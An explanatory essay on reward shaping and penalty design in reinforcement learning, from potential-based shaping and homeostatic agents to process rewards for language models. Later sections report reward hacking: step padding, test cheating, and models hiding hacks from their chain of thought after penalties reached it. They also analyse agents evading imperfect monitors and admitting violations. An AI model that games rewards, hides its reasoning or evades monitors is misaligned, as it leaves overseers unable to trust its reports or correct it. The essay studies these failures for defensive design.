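Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × best (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q, so Q − Φ gives the values in the new problem. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it cannot change which action is best.

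*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same shift applies to suboptimal policies, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. This is useful because trained agents are rarely optimal.

The second half of the theorem still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some environments. The bonus of 0.5 is harmless in the alarm room, and would reward the agent for starting alarms only if the noise penalty were smaller, for instance 0.3 per step instead of 1. A designer who uses such a bonus has to check the loops in the particular environment.

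Klassen illustrates the failure with a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move loses 1, and reaching the goal at the far end earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, riding one position forward and one back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the bicycle can earn any amount by going back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, the backward move loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2 overall. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had encountered this problem in 1998, in a more realistic simulation. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal without punishing it for cycling away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

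The theorem holds for any potential, but a good choice makes learning much easier. Ideally, Φ is the value of each state under the best policy. The alarm room's potentials of 0 and −1 are these values. Together with the ordinary penalty, they give the agent 0 for each correct action (waiting in quiet, or switching off a sounding alarm) and −0.9 for each mistake, so it can find the best policy without looking more than one step ahead. Designers seldom know the true values, but a rough estimate can be enough. In a grid where the agent lost a point per step and its moves went as intended 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues set Φ to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

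The potential may also change during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews extensions of the theorem to potentials that vary with time. The shaping rewards still cancel if the potential has the same value when the agent enters a state as when it leaves. If the designer changes that value in between, the difference remains in the agent's total reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that modern systems often revise their guidance as value estimates improve or novelty wears off, but the classical guarantee covers only a fixed potential.

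### Why a homeostatic agent doesn't starve itself

Some models of hunger and thirst use the plain difference. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called the *set point*. The animal's *drive* D grows with its distance from the set point, and the reward is the drop in drive: D before the outcome minus D after it. With Φ = −D, this is the plain difference. For any path that ends at the set point, Keramati and Gutkin prove that

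total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. As long as γ is below 1, the path with the most reward is the one with the least deviation.

So such an agent has no incentive to make itself hungry, even though food earns it more reward when it is hungrier. Suppose the drive is the square of the hunger. Going from 0 to 1 to 2 units of hunger gives rewards of −1 and then −3, and a meal that brings the agent back to 0 gives 4, four times the reward for a meal after one unit of hunger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is still −1 − 2.7 + 3.24 = −0.46, whereas an agent that never gets hungry gets 0. Keramati and Gutkin even predict the reverse of relief-seeking: an animal offered one outcome that reduces its deviation and one that increases it should take the reduction first.

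The result depends on discounting. With γ = 1, only the start and end of a path count, so the agent would be indifferent to a detour through dangerous hunger if it ate in the end. The protection is still weak when γ is just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a unit of drive is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.01 per step, which other rewards can easily outweigh. One remedy is to make the drive term large. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to gather two kinds of food. They multiplied the drop in squared distance from the set point by 100 and subtracted much smaller penalties for effort and bad posture.

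The simulated animal died if its nutrients strayed too far, which ended the episode. This form of reward needs no separate penalty for dying, because drive stops changing after death and the animal's total reward is the same as if it had stayed at the fatal deviation forever.

In the original model, an agent that reached the set point could stay there by doing nothing, but real bodies use up their reserves. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues extended the theory to continuous time and to bodies that drift from the set point on their own in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021). They found that the equivalence between reward and stability still held. Their agent repeatedly gets hungry and eats, as an animal does, but gains nothing from the hunger.

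A homeostatic agent may still increase its own drive on purpose. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue preceded an injection of alcohol that would lower the body's temperature. The agent learned to warm itself when the cue appeared, which moved it away from the set point at first but reduced the deviation later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) give fever as another example in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases, the agent accepts the early deviation because the total deviation is smaller. It would do the same with a plain penalty on the level of deviation, although an observer might mistake either response for relief-seeking.

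A small addition to the reward can remove the protection. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for tasty food to the reward for reducing drive, and their agent settles at a weight above its set point. The same bonus could also reward self-starvation. If the agent can make itself hungry by one unit and then eat, the cycle earns −1 + 0.9 × (1 + T), which is positive when T exceeds 0.11. This matches the threshold in the alarm room, where a charge of 1 requires a bonus of 1.11.

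### A test with agents in a maze

The arithmetic describes an ideal learner, but real training can go differently. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares the two using 160 training runs. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the other. A wall with a single opening stood in the way in one task, and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every time, and the agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area of cells around itself. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower crossings, and an episode stopped after 324 steps.

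All runs used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with the same settings and γ = 0.99, and differed only in the reward. One group had the goal reward alone. Two groups also had a potential-based reward, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. One of these used the straight-line distance, and the other used the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. Another group received a bonus for each step that reduced the straight-line distance and lost nothing for moving away. This progress-only bonus uses the same information as the straight-line potential, but it is the extreme case of weighting losses less than gains.

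For the lava task with the larger view, ten runs per condition gave these results:

| Extra reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Progress-only bonus | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest route | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |

"Early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps. None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned either task, although every other group reached at least 97 percent success in the wall task. When the researchers had these agents always take their preferred action, the agents went in loops in 100 percent of episodes in one task and 99.7 percent in the other.

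Khabibullaev and Dandekar had calculated that this might happen. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 in progress. Repeated forever, this loop is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0, about as much as reaching the goal. The agents that looped until the time limit collected between 11.0 and 11.5 points of undiscounted bonus. With the straight-line potential, the corresponding totals were 2.05 to 2.50. Because the two groups received the same distance signal, this is strong evidence that the form of the reward caused the looping.

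A potential that doesn't change the best policy doesn't necessarily help the agent find it. In the lava task, the straight-line potential did no better than the plain goal reward. The shortest-route potential did better, though the difference was clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007) than with the larger one, where it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Agents without it mostly failed because they never found the opening, which the shortest route passes through. The researchers found no sign that the size of the view changed how much shaping helped, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

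#### A reward for dying

The straight-line potential more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava, because it rewarded a form of penalty removal. The potential is negative everywhere in the maze, and the theorem requires every ending to have the same potential, which is 0 by convention. Stepping into the lava therefore raises the potential from Φ(s) to 0 and earns the agent −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, this is about +0.5, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. Similarly, if the alarm room had a door that ended the episode, walking out while the alarm sounded would earn +1, as much as switching it off.

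The optimal policy is still safe. An episode that ends at the goal collects the same discounted total from the potential as one that ends in the lava, but in smaller amounts along the way, and the goal also gives its own reward. But an agent that has rarely reached the goal has had little chance to learn this. Deaths rose less with the shortest-route potential when the view was large, from 22.5 to 28.9 percent, and more when it was small, from 18.7 to 43.0 percent.

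The researchers tried lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava as a warning, but early deaths stayed at 56.3 percent. The lack of improvement is what one should expect from the formula, because lowering Φ(s) reduces the reward for approaching the lava but raises the reward for stepping in. If deaths matter in themselves, the designer should put a penalty for them into the level reward, where no later reward cancels it.

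#### The payment for staying in a bad state

In the alarm room, the discounted difference gives the agent +0.1 for every step on which the alarm stays on. This reward is part of how the rule works. Switching the alarm on gives −0.9. The agent can recover this by switching it off on the next step, for +1 discounted to 0.9, or by leaving it on forever, for 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. The two totals are equal, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the alarm on.

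The single reward for switching the alarm off and the per-step rewards for leaving it on have equal totals only if the per-step rewards go on forever and the agent discounts them. Suppose that an episode starts with the alarm sounding and stops after 20 steps. Leaving the alarm on then earns a discounted total of 0.88, and switching it off at once earns 1. Without discounting, leaving it on earns 2 and switching it off still earns 1. The stuck agent collects a reward at every step until the time limit, whereas success would have ended these rewards early. In the alarm room, the ordinary penalty of 1 per noisy step is far larger than the per-step reward, but the maze had no such penalty for standing still.

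With the shortest-route potential, the agent in the maze received a reward of 0.01 per step at the starting distance. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24 points, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. The theorem is about the discounted total for the whole episode, which the time limit changes by at most about 0.04. But PPO learns from single steps and short stretches, and in these experiments it also rescaled the rewards according to their size.

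In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-route potential never learned the task. In these runs, the agent looped until the time limit in almost every episode, while the other seven runs ended with success rates of 94 to 100 percent. All ten runs without shaping learned the task. In the failed runs, the agent earned 2.51 to 2.77 points, without discounting, in an episode that timed out, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 it earned in one that reached the goal.

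This fits the explanation that the small positive rewards caused the loops. The researchers tested it by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, which differs from adding a constant to every reward. Standing still then gave a small negative reward instead of a positive one. If the positive rewards had caused the loops, the loops should have disappeared, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and 47 percent of test episodes had loops, against 41 percent before. With so few runs, the positive rewards could still be part of the cause, but they can't be all of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test. PPO relies on value estimates, and shaping shifts the correct estimates by Φ. An agent with a small view cannot see how far away the goal is, so it may have been unable to learn the shifted values. Rescaling the rewards could also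 have interfered.

### Language models that repeated their steps

Some language models are trained with rewards similar to the progress-only bonus. A model solves a mathematics problem by writing a series of reasoning steps. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish rewards for the final answer from rewards for each step, and note that the training objective adds up the step rewards. These rewards usually come from a *process reward model*, a second network that estimates whether a step is correct. If its scores are positive, every additional step adds to the total, just as every press that ends an alarm adds a bonus.

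*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a process reward for each step added to the reward for a correct answer. The model's answers grew longer and split into more steps, until a step consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one answer, to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, the opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Empty steps further on scored 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many that the total reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points, so about 40 empty steps earned more reward than solving the problem. On the MATH benchmark, the model solved 24.9 percent of problems before training, 30.6 percent after training with the reward for correct answers alone, and 11.2 percent after a single round of training with the added process reward.

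Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. No step can then have a positive reward, so a model cannot gain by adding steps. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. These rewards always add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow, because the intermediate scores cancel.

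Delta's terms cancel when added up, as a potential's do, but Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one, so it doesn't reward progress. It can still guide the model because the training algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point onwards. For the step that scored 0.8, these rewards are 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to the step's own score. This relies on adding the rewards without discounting, as Gao and colleagues do.

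| Training reward | Problems solved on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With raw process reward, after one round | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

These figures are for the model's single most likely answer. When the model sampled its answers at random, all three repaired rewards did about one percentage point better than rewarding correct answers alone. The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but the process reward added little to what the model learned from correct answers.

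### How designers limit process rewards now

Two years later, the problem is well known. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that summing the step rewards is a primary cause of such exploitation and that using the minimum of the future rewards substantially reduces it. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a process reward model from expert solutions and uses the average step reward instead of the sum when training it, to limit exploitation.

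To see how these choices differ, suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and the model then repeats the first step ten times, scoring 0.9 each time.

| How the scores combine | Three steps | With ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Averaging caps the reward but doesn't remove the incentive to add filler, because good filler dilutes a bad step. Gao and colleagues had found something similar in tests on artificial solutions, where a reward adjusted for length could still favour a solution that kept repeating its last sentence. With the minimum, only improving the worst step raises the reward.

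*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a potential as the share of reasoning steps that a checking program accepts as valid, and recommends rewarding the model for changes in it. If the potential returns to 0 at the end, as the theorem requires, the final step cancels the reward accumulated from earlier changes, so repetition cannot raise the total. The guide also describes process reward models in general as an application of the theorem, which is true only if their scores enter the reward as differences in a potential. Gao and colleagues' experiment used the raw scores instead, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

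Other designers keep the step scores and add rules against abuse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a correct final answer earns 1.0 regardless of its steps, and a specific near miss earns 0.6. Only the remaining answers receive credit for their steps. A model that goes in circles without reaching the correct answer loses 0.3, and one that omits the required answer format loses 0.5, though the total never falls below 0. An answer with step credit of 0.5 would drop to 0.2 for looping. The looping penalty is simple to add, but it only works if the grader recognises the loop, whereas with a potential the scores cancel even if the loop goes unnoticed.

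These methods don't help if the scores are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a process reward model may give high scores to steps that merely look plausible, so that the trained model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Taking the minimum or the difference of such scores limits how much reward a model can get by repeating itself, but a solution of convincing but false steps can still receive the maximum score for its reasoning.

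## Dropping, shifting or waiving penalties

A well-chosen potential removes the agent's incentive to start alarms, but the alarm still brings penalties, and their unexpected end still produces a positive prediction error. A designer who wants to avoid relief altogether might try to eliminate negative rewards. In the alarm room, adding 1 to every reward would do this, since a quiet step would then give +1 and a noisy step 0.

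### Making every reward positive

As with the fixed aspiration level, a constant c added to every reward in an endless task raises every policy's return equally:

Σ γᵗ(rₜ + c) = Σ γᵗrₜ + c/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that amount is 10. If the alarm is sounding at the start, never pressing is now worth 0 instead of −10, and pressing only when the alarm sounds is worth 9 instead of −1. Pressing when the alarm sounds is still better by 9, so the agent behaves as before. The loop test's result is also unchanged, because an agent that waits receives the constant too.

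The prediction errors do not change either, once the agent has learned the new values. Each value estimate is then higher by c/(1 − γ), and the new error is

δ′ = (r + c) + γ × [V̂(s′) + c/(1 − γ)] − [V̂(s) + c/(1 − γ)]

The three added terms sum to c − (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ) = 0, so δ′ = δ. With the shifted rewards, the agent with the broken switch had settled on estimates of 0 for the sounding alarm and 10 for quiet. When it first presses the repaired switch, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9, the same as with the negative rewards. An agent that has never received a negative reward can therefore still have relief in the prediction-error sense.

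Daswani and Leike require any measure of an agent's happiness to stay the same when a constant is added to every reward. Such a shift leaves the structure of the learning problem unchanged, they argue, so a measure that varied with the constant would reflect only how the designer chose to number the rewards. Behaviour doesn't reveal the constant. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, an observer who sees only the optimal policy cannot distinguish between two reward functions that both lead to it.

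The shift does have an effect while the estimates catch up. Suppose the agent sits in a quiet room and corrects its estimate by a tenth of each prediction error. The first shifted reward produces an error of +1, and each later error is 1 percent smaller than the one before, so the error halves in about 69 steps. If the designer removes the constant after the estimate has caught up, the agent gets the same series of errors with a minus sign, so losing the extra point works like a penalty.

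The constant can also affect what the agent tries early in training. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) points out that a neural network's first value estimates are usually near 0. A positive shift raises the true values well above that, so actions the agent has tried look better than those it hasn't, and it tends to repeat them. A negative shift makes the tried actions look worse, which encourages exploration. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the shift may affect how long the agent takes to find it.

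Shrinking the penalty reduces relief, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies the prediction errors by the same number. With a penalty of 0.5 per noisy step, the repaired switch produces a prediction error of +4.5. The designer could eliminate relief only by dropping the penalty, which would also remove the agent's reason to keep the room quiet.

### When the agent decides how long a task lasts

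The argument above depends on the agent receiving the constant on the same number of steps whatever it does. If the agent controls when the task ends, the constant changes what it should do.

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 on each step of a job until it finishes, which earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, finishing at once is worth 1 and never finishing is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. The designer then adds 0.2 to every reward to get rid of the negative numbers. Finishing at once is now worth 1.2, but working forever earns 0.1 per step, which is worth 10, so the best policy is never to finish. In general, adding a constant c to every reward makes finishing at once worth 1 + c and never finishing worth 100c − 10, so never finishing is better than finishing at once when c exceeds about 0.11.

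A negative shift causes the opposite problem. If the alarm room has a door that ends the episode, an agent in a quiet room gets 0 whether it stays or leaves. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward changes the total to −1 for staying and −0.1 for leaving at once, so the agent leaves even though nothing is wrong.

In both examples the agent receives the constant only while the task is running, and the reward after the end is implicitly 0. The designer can fix this by continuing to give the constant after the end. For the robot, 0.2 on every later step is worth 0.2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 19.8, which the designer can add as a single reward at the finish. Finishing at once is then worth 21 and never finishing is worth 10, a difference of 11, as it was before the shift.

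Designers can create this problem without choosing a constant, because many systems learn their rewards from data. In some forms of imitation learning, a second network scores how closely each action resembles an expert's, and the score serves as the reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that if the scores are always positive, the agent tends to prolong the episode even when it should be completing a task, and if they are always negative, it tends to end the episode as soon as it can. In an environment where episodes could end in several ways, the agent with negative scores failed to learn the task. One remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends and add its discounted sum to the reward for the final step. This sum serves the same purpose as the lump sum of 19.8, but the system estimates it.

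Rewards learned from human preferences can contain an arbitrary constant. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding a constant to the learned quantity doesn't change how well it fits the preferences. If episodes differ in length, the constant that training happens to produce may determine whether finishing looks attractive. The paper suggests including endless steps with a reward of 0 after each episode ends, which gives the learned rewards a fixed reference level.

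*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) takes a more heuristic approach and assigns a low value to terminal states, whether rewards are positive or negative. This should help when an episode ends in failure, such as a robot falling over, but when the terminal state is the goal, it presumably discourages the agent from reaching it.

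A designer can use two small tasks from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic environments, to check whether a learner is biased towards ending episodes early or prolonging them. In each task, the agent either alternates between two states until time runs out or moves to a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A learner biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1, and a learner with the opposite bias does the reverse. Using only one task could therefore hide the bias.

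### Hiding what triggers a penalty

A better reason to drop some penalties is that an agent can end a penalty by hiding what triggers it. The reward in the alarm room has so far depended on the alarm itself, but in a real room it would depend on a microphone. Suppose the alarm is sounding, and the agent needs three steps to reach the switch but only one to muffle the microphone with a cloth. Its total discounted penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if it goes to the switch, but only 1 if it covers the microphone and leaves the alarm sounding.

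*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this tampering with the input of the reward function, as opposed to changing the function. The paper gives two conditions for such an event to be an instrumental goal, or a means of getting reward: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward the agent observes. Both conditions hold for the cloth. Shifting the rewards wouldn't help, since an agent that earns +1 for every step of apparent quiet gains just as much from the cloth.

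Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. For example, an agent might expect 0.6 points if it follows the rule and 1 point if it breaks it, but it loses 2 points if caught. If the monitor catches 30 percent of violations, breaking the rule is worth 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points, which is less than the agent gets by following it. If the agent learns to evade the monitor so that only 10 percent are caught, breaking the rule is worth 0.8 points, which is more. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, because it gets better at evasion.

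Raising the penalty to 5 would restore the deterrent in this example, since 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. However, it would also make evasion more valuable, because each further percentage-point reduction in the detection rate would be worth 0.05 to the agent instead of 0.02.

Some designers withhold the reward instead of imposing a penalty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with a judge that examined solutions that passed the tests. Those it classified as reward hacks (ways of passing without doing the intended work) received zero. Relative to the reward of 1 that the hack would otherwise earn, this is a penalty of 1. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, a hack that always passes has an expected reward of 0.7, while an honest attempt that succeeds 60 percent of the time has an expected reward of 0.6. On a task where honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the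 time, the judge would have to catch more than 95 percent of hacks for honesty to earn more. The honest success rate therefore matters as much as the quality of the judge. For this reason, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when training teaches a model to bluff, measures the success rate of the honest alternative.

Beam's developers also made hacking harder. They evaluated each solution in a separate environment so that changes the model made to its own environment could not affect the tests. They removed files that could reveal the reference solution. These measures discourage hacking without a penalty, so they give the model no reason to hide it.

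### Penalties on a model's written reasoning

Concealment does the most damage when the penalty depends on something the designer uses to monitor the agent. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Penalizing those signs can teach the model to stop cheating, or to keep cheating without writing about it.

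*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

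If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. But these are only two runs, and the figures don't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

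Such accidents are easy to overlook. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in training Claude Mythos that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before Anthropic noticed it.

The remedy is to leave this penalty out. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's report, quotes the company's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the policy removes the direct route from the reasoning to the reward, so the model gains nothing directly by hiding its thoughts.

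A penalty on the final answer can also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment with a task that a model could pass only by cheating. The researchers had changed the target answer, so the model had to read it from the checking program or alter that program. They penalised the model for mentioning this in its final output, using a judge that never saw the chain of thought or the commands. Early in training, the reasoning openly mentioned reading the checking program. Later, the model went through the motions of solving the problem again and didn't mention the program. So dropping a penalty on the reasoning may not be enough to keep cheating visible there if a penalty on similar words in the answer remains.

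### Waiving a penalty in return for an admission

A designer can waive a penalty only for an agent that admits what it did, instead of dropping it for everyone. This gives the designer information about the agent's behavior. But the waiver still removes a penalty, and the agent can bring that about by misbehaving and then admitting it.

The table reuses the numbers from Baum's setting, where behaving well is worth 0.6, breaking the rule gains 1, and getting caught carries a penalty of 2. It adds the option of admitting the violation, with the penalty either waived entirely or reduced to 0.5.

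| What the agent does | 30% of hidden violations caught | 10% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Breaks the rule and hides it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Breaks the rule and admits it, full waiver | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Breaks the rule and admits it, charge of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the better monitor and no waiver, the agent follows the rule. A full waiver gives it a reason to break the rule and admit it. The reduced penalty works because the agent still does best by following the rule, and if it has broken the rule, it does better to admit it than to hide it. With the weaker monitor, the reduced penalty fails, and the agent breaks the rule and hides it.

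Let h be the value of behaving well, g the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of detection, c the penalty and a the charge after an admission. Good behaviour beats admitted misbehaviour if a > g − h, and admitting beats hiding if a < pc. A charge that satisfies both exists only if pc > g − h, which is also the condition for the ordinary penalty to deter hidden violations without any waiver. A waiver therefore can't make up for a monitor that is too weak. It is useful because it gives the agent a reason to report violations that happen anyway, for instance because the agent is still experimenting or has misjudged the rule.

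Adding a bonus for admissions makes matters worse. If the bonus is larger than the penalty, the agent gains net reward from each admission. An agent that has done nothing wrong can also earn the bonus by inventing an offence if nobody checks whether the admission is true.

#### A separate reward for the report

The designer can avoid this trade-off by rewarding the report only for its accuracy and not letting its contents affect the task reward. Suppose a report judged accurate earns 1 point, one judged false earns 0, and the judge catches 30 percent of false denials. An agent that has broken the rule has an expected reward of 1 for admitting it and 0.7 for denying it, with the same task reward either way. Admitting is better however weak the judge is, provided that the judge catches some false denials and accepts true admissions.

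An agent that behaved well also receives a reward of 1 for saying so. The report's reward is the same for good and bad behaviour, so it neither encourages nor deters misbehaviour. Any deterrent has to come from the task reward, which can keep its ordinary penalty as long as detection doesn't rely on the report. If developers start to penalise the misbehaviour an agent admits, admitting it will again lower the agent's total reward, and the agent may earn more by hiding it.

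The judge could also confirm true reports of bad behaviour more reliably than true reports of good behaviour. If it accepts 95 percent of true admissions but only 90 percent of true statements that nothing went wrong, misbehaving earns an extra 0.05 on average. To prevent this, the training algorithm can credit the report's reward only to the words of the report, not to the actions before it.

#### Whether models can and do admit violations

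An agent can admit to reward hacking only if it recognises what it did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that two judges had labelled as reward hacking. In 59.3 percent of the runs, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid, so agents often knew enough to make an admission. But in 42.7 percent of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, which tells the reader what the agent did but not that anything was wrong with it.

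*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that models' tendency to admit failure was unstable under reinforcement learning. The study used a controlled reporting task, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is in deployed models.

Penalising a model based on its own self-report also penalises honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) compares such a penalty with one based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Honest solutions that passed the tests had an average self-report score of 0.30, which lowered their reward by 0.6 points, while their average detector score was 0.007. With longer training, the self-report score of honest solutions rose to 0.37. Both penalties kept cheating to about 1 percent. The rate of honest passes was 21.5 percent with the detector and 16.8 percent with the self-report, but with seven pairs of runs this difference could be chance.

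Agents sometimes need no reward for honesty. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification. Five of the seven models tested cheated to pass the test, in 88 percent of the relevant episodes. When the researchers added one sentence clarifying which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Some agents had earlier justified cheating by calling the tests "the source of truth", which suggests that the ambiguity gave them an excuse. Designers would do well to look for such contradictions before adding a penalty, because an agent that hasn't broken a rule doesn't need a waiver to report honestly.

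## Comparing reward with past rewards

Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. A designer can also subtract a running average of the agent's past rewards, so that the agent gets used to what it usually receives. The agent can lower this average by making things worse for a while, but an agent that weighs gains and losses equally loses overall by doing so, as long as a few conditions hold.

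### How the average takes back what it gives

Let b be the reference point. On each step the agent receives r − b, and the reference then moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward:

b_{t+1} = (1 − α)b_t + αr_t

Suppose the alarm room has been quiet for so long that the reference is 0, and then the alarm sounds for a single step. With α = 0.5, the agent receives the following:

| Step | Level reward | Reference | Reward received |
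|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Quiet | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Quiet | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Quiet | 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

The silence after the alarm brings relief that fades over several steps. Without discounting, the relief would add up to 1 and cancel the penalty. With γ = 0.9, it adds up to only 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.09 + … = 0.82, so the agent loses 0.18 overall.

The general result takes only a little algebra. Let R be the ordinary return, Σγᵗr_t, and let B be the discounted sum of the references, Σγᵗb_t, so that the agent's new return is R − B. Every reference after b₀ is a mixture of the previous reference and the previous reward, which gives

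B = b₀ + γ[(1 − α)B + αR]

Solving for B and subtracting it from R gives

new return = R × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − α)) − b₀/(1 − γ(1 − α))

For γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the factor on R is 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18 and the factor on b₀ is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. The agent cannot change b₀ once it has started, and 0.18 is positive, so this kind of habituation does not change how policies rank by return. An agent that starts in a quiet room with b₀ = 0 and presses the switch at every step gets −0.86 instead of −4.74, which is still worse than the 0 it gets for leaving the switch alone.

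At α = 1, the reference is the previous reward, and the new return is (1 − γ)R − b₀. This is again the plain difference, with the level reward as the potential. At α = 0, the reference stays at its initial value.

The comparison also shrinks the level reward relative to everything else. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, the factor on R is about 0.02. If the designer subtracts 0.05 per press after making the comparison, the agent won't switch off an alarm that would stop by itself two steps later, because the two noisy steps reduce its return by only 0.04.

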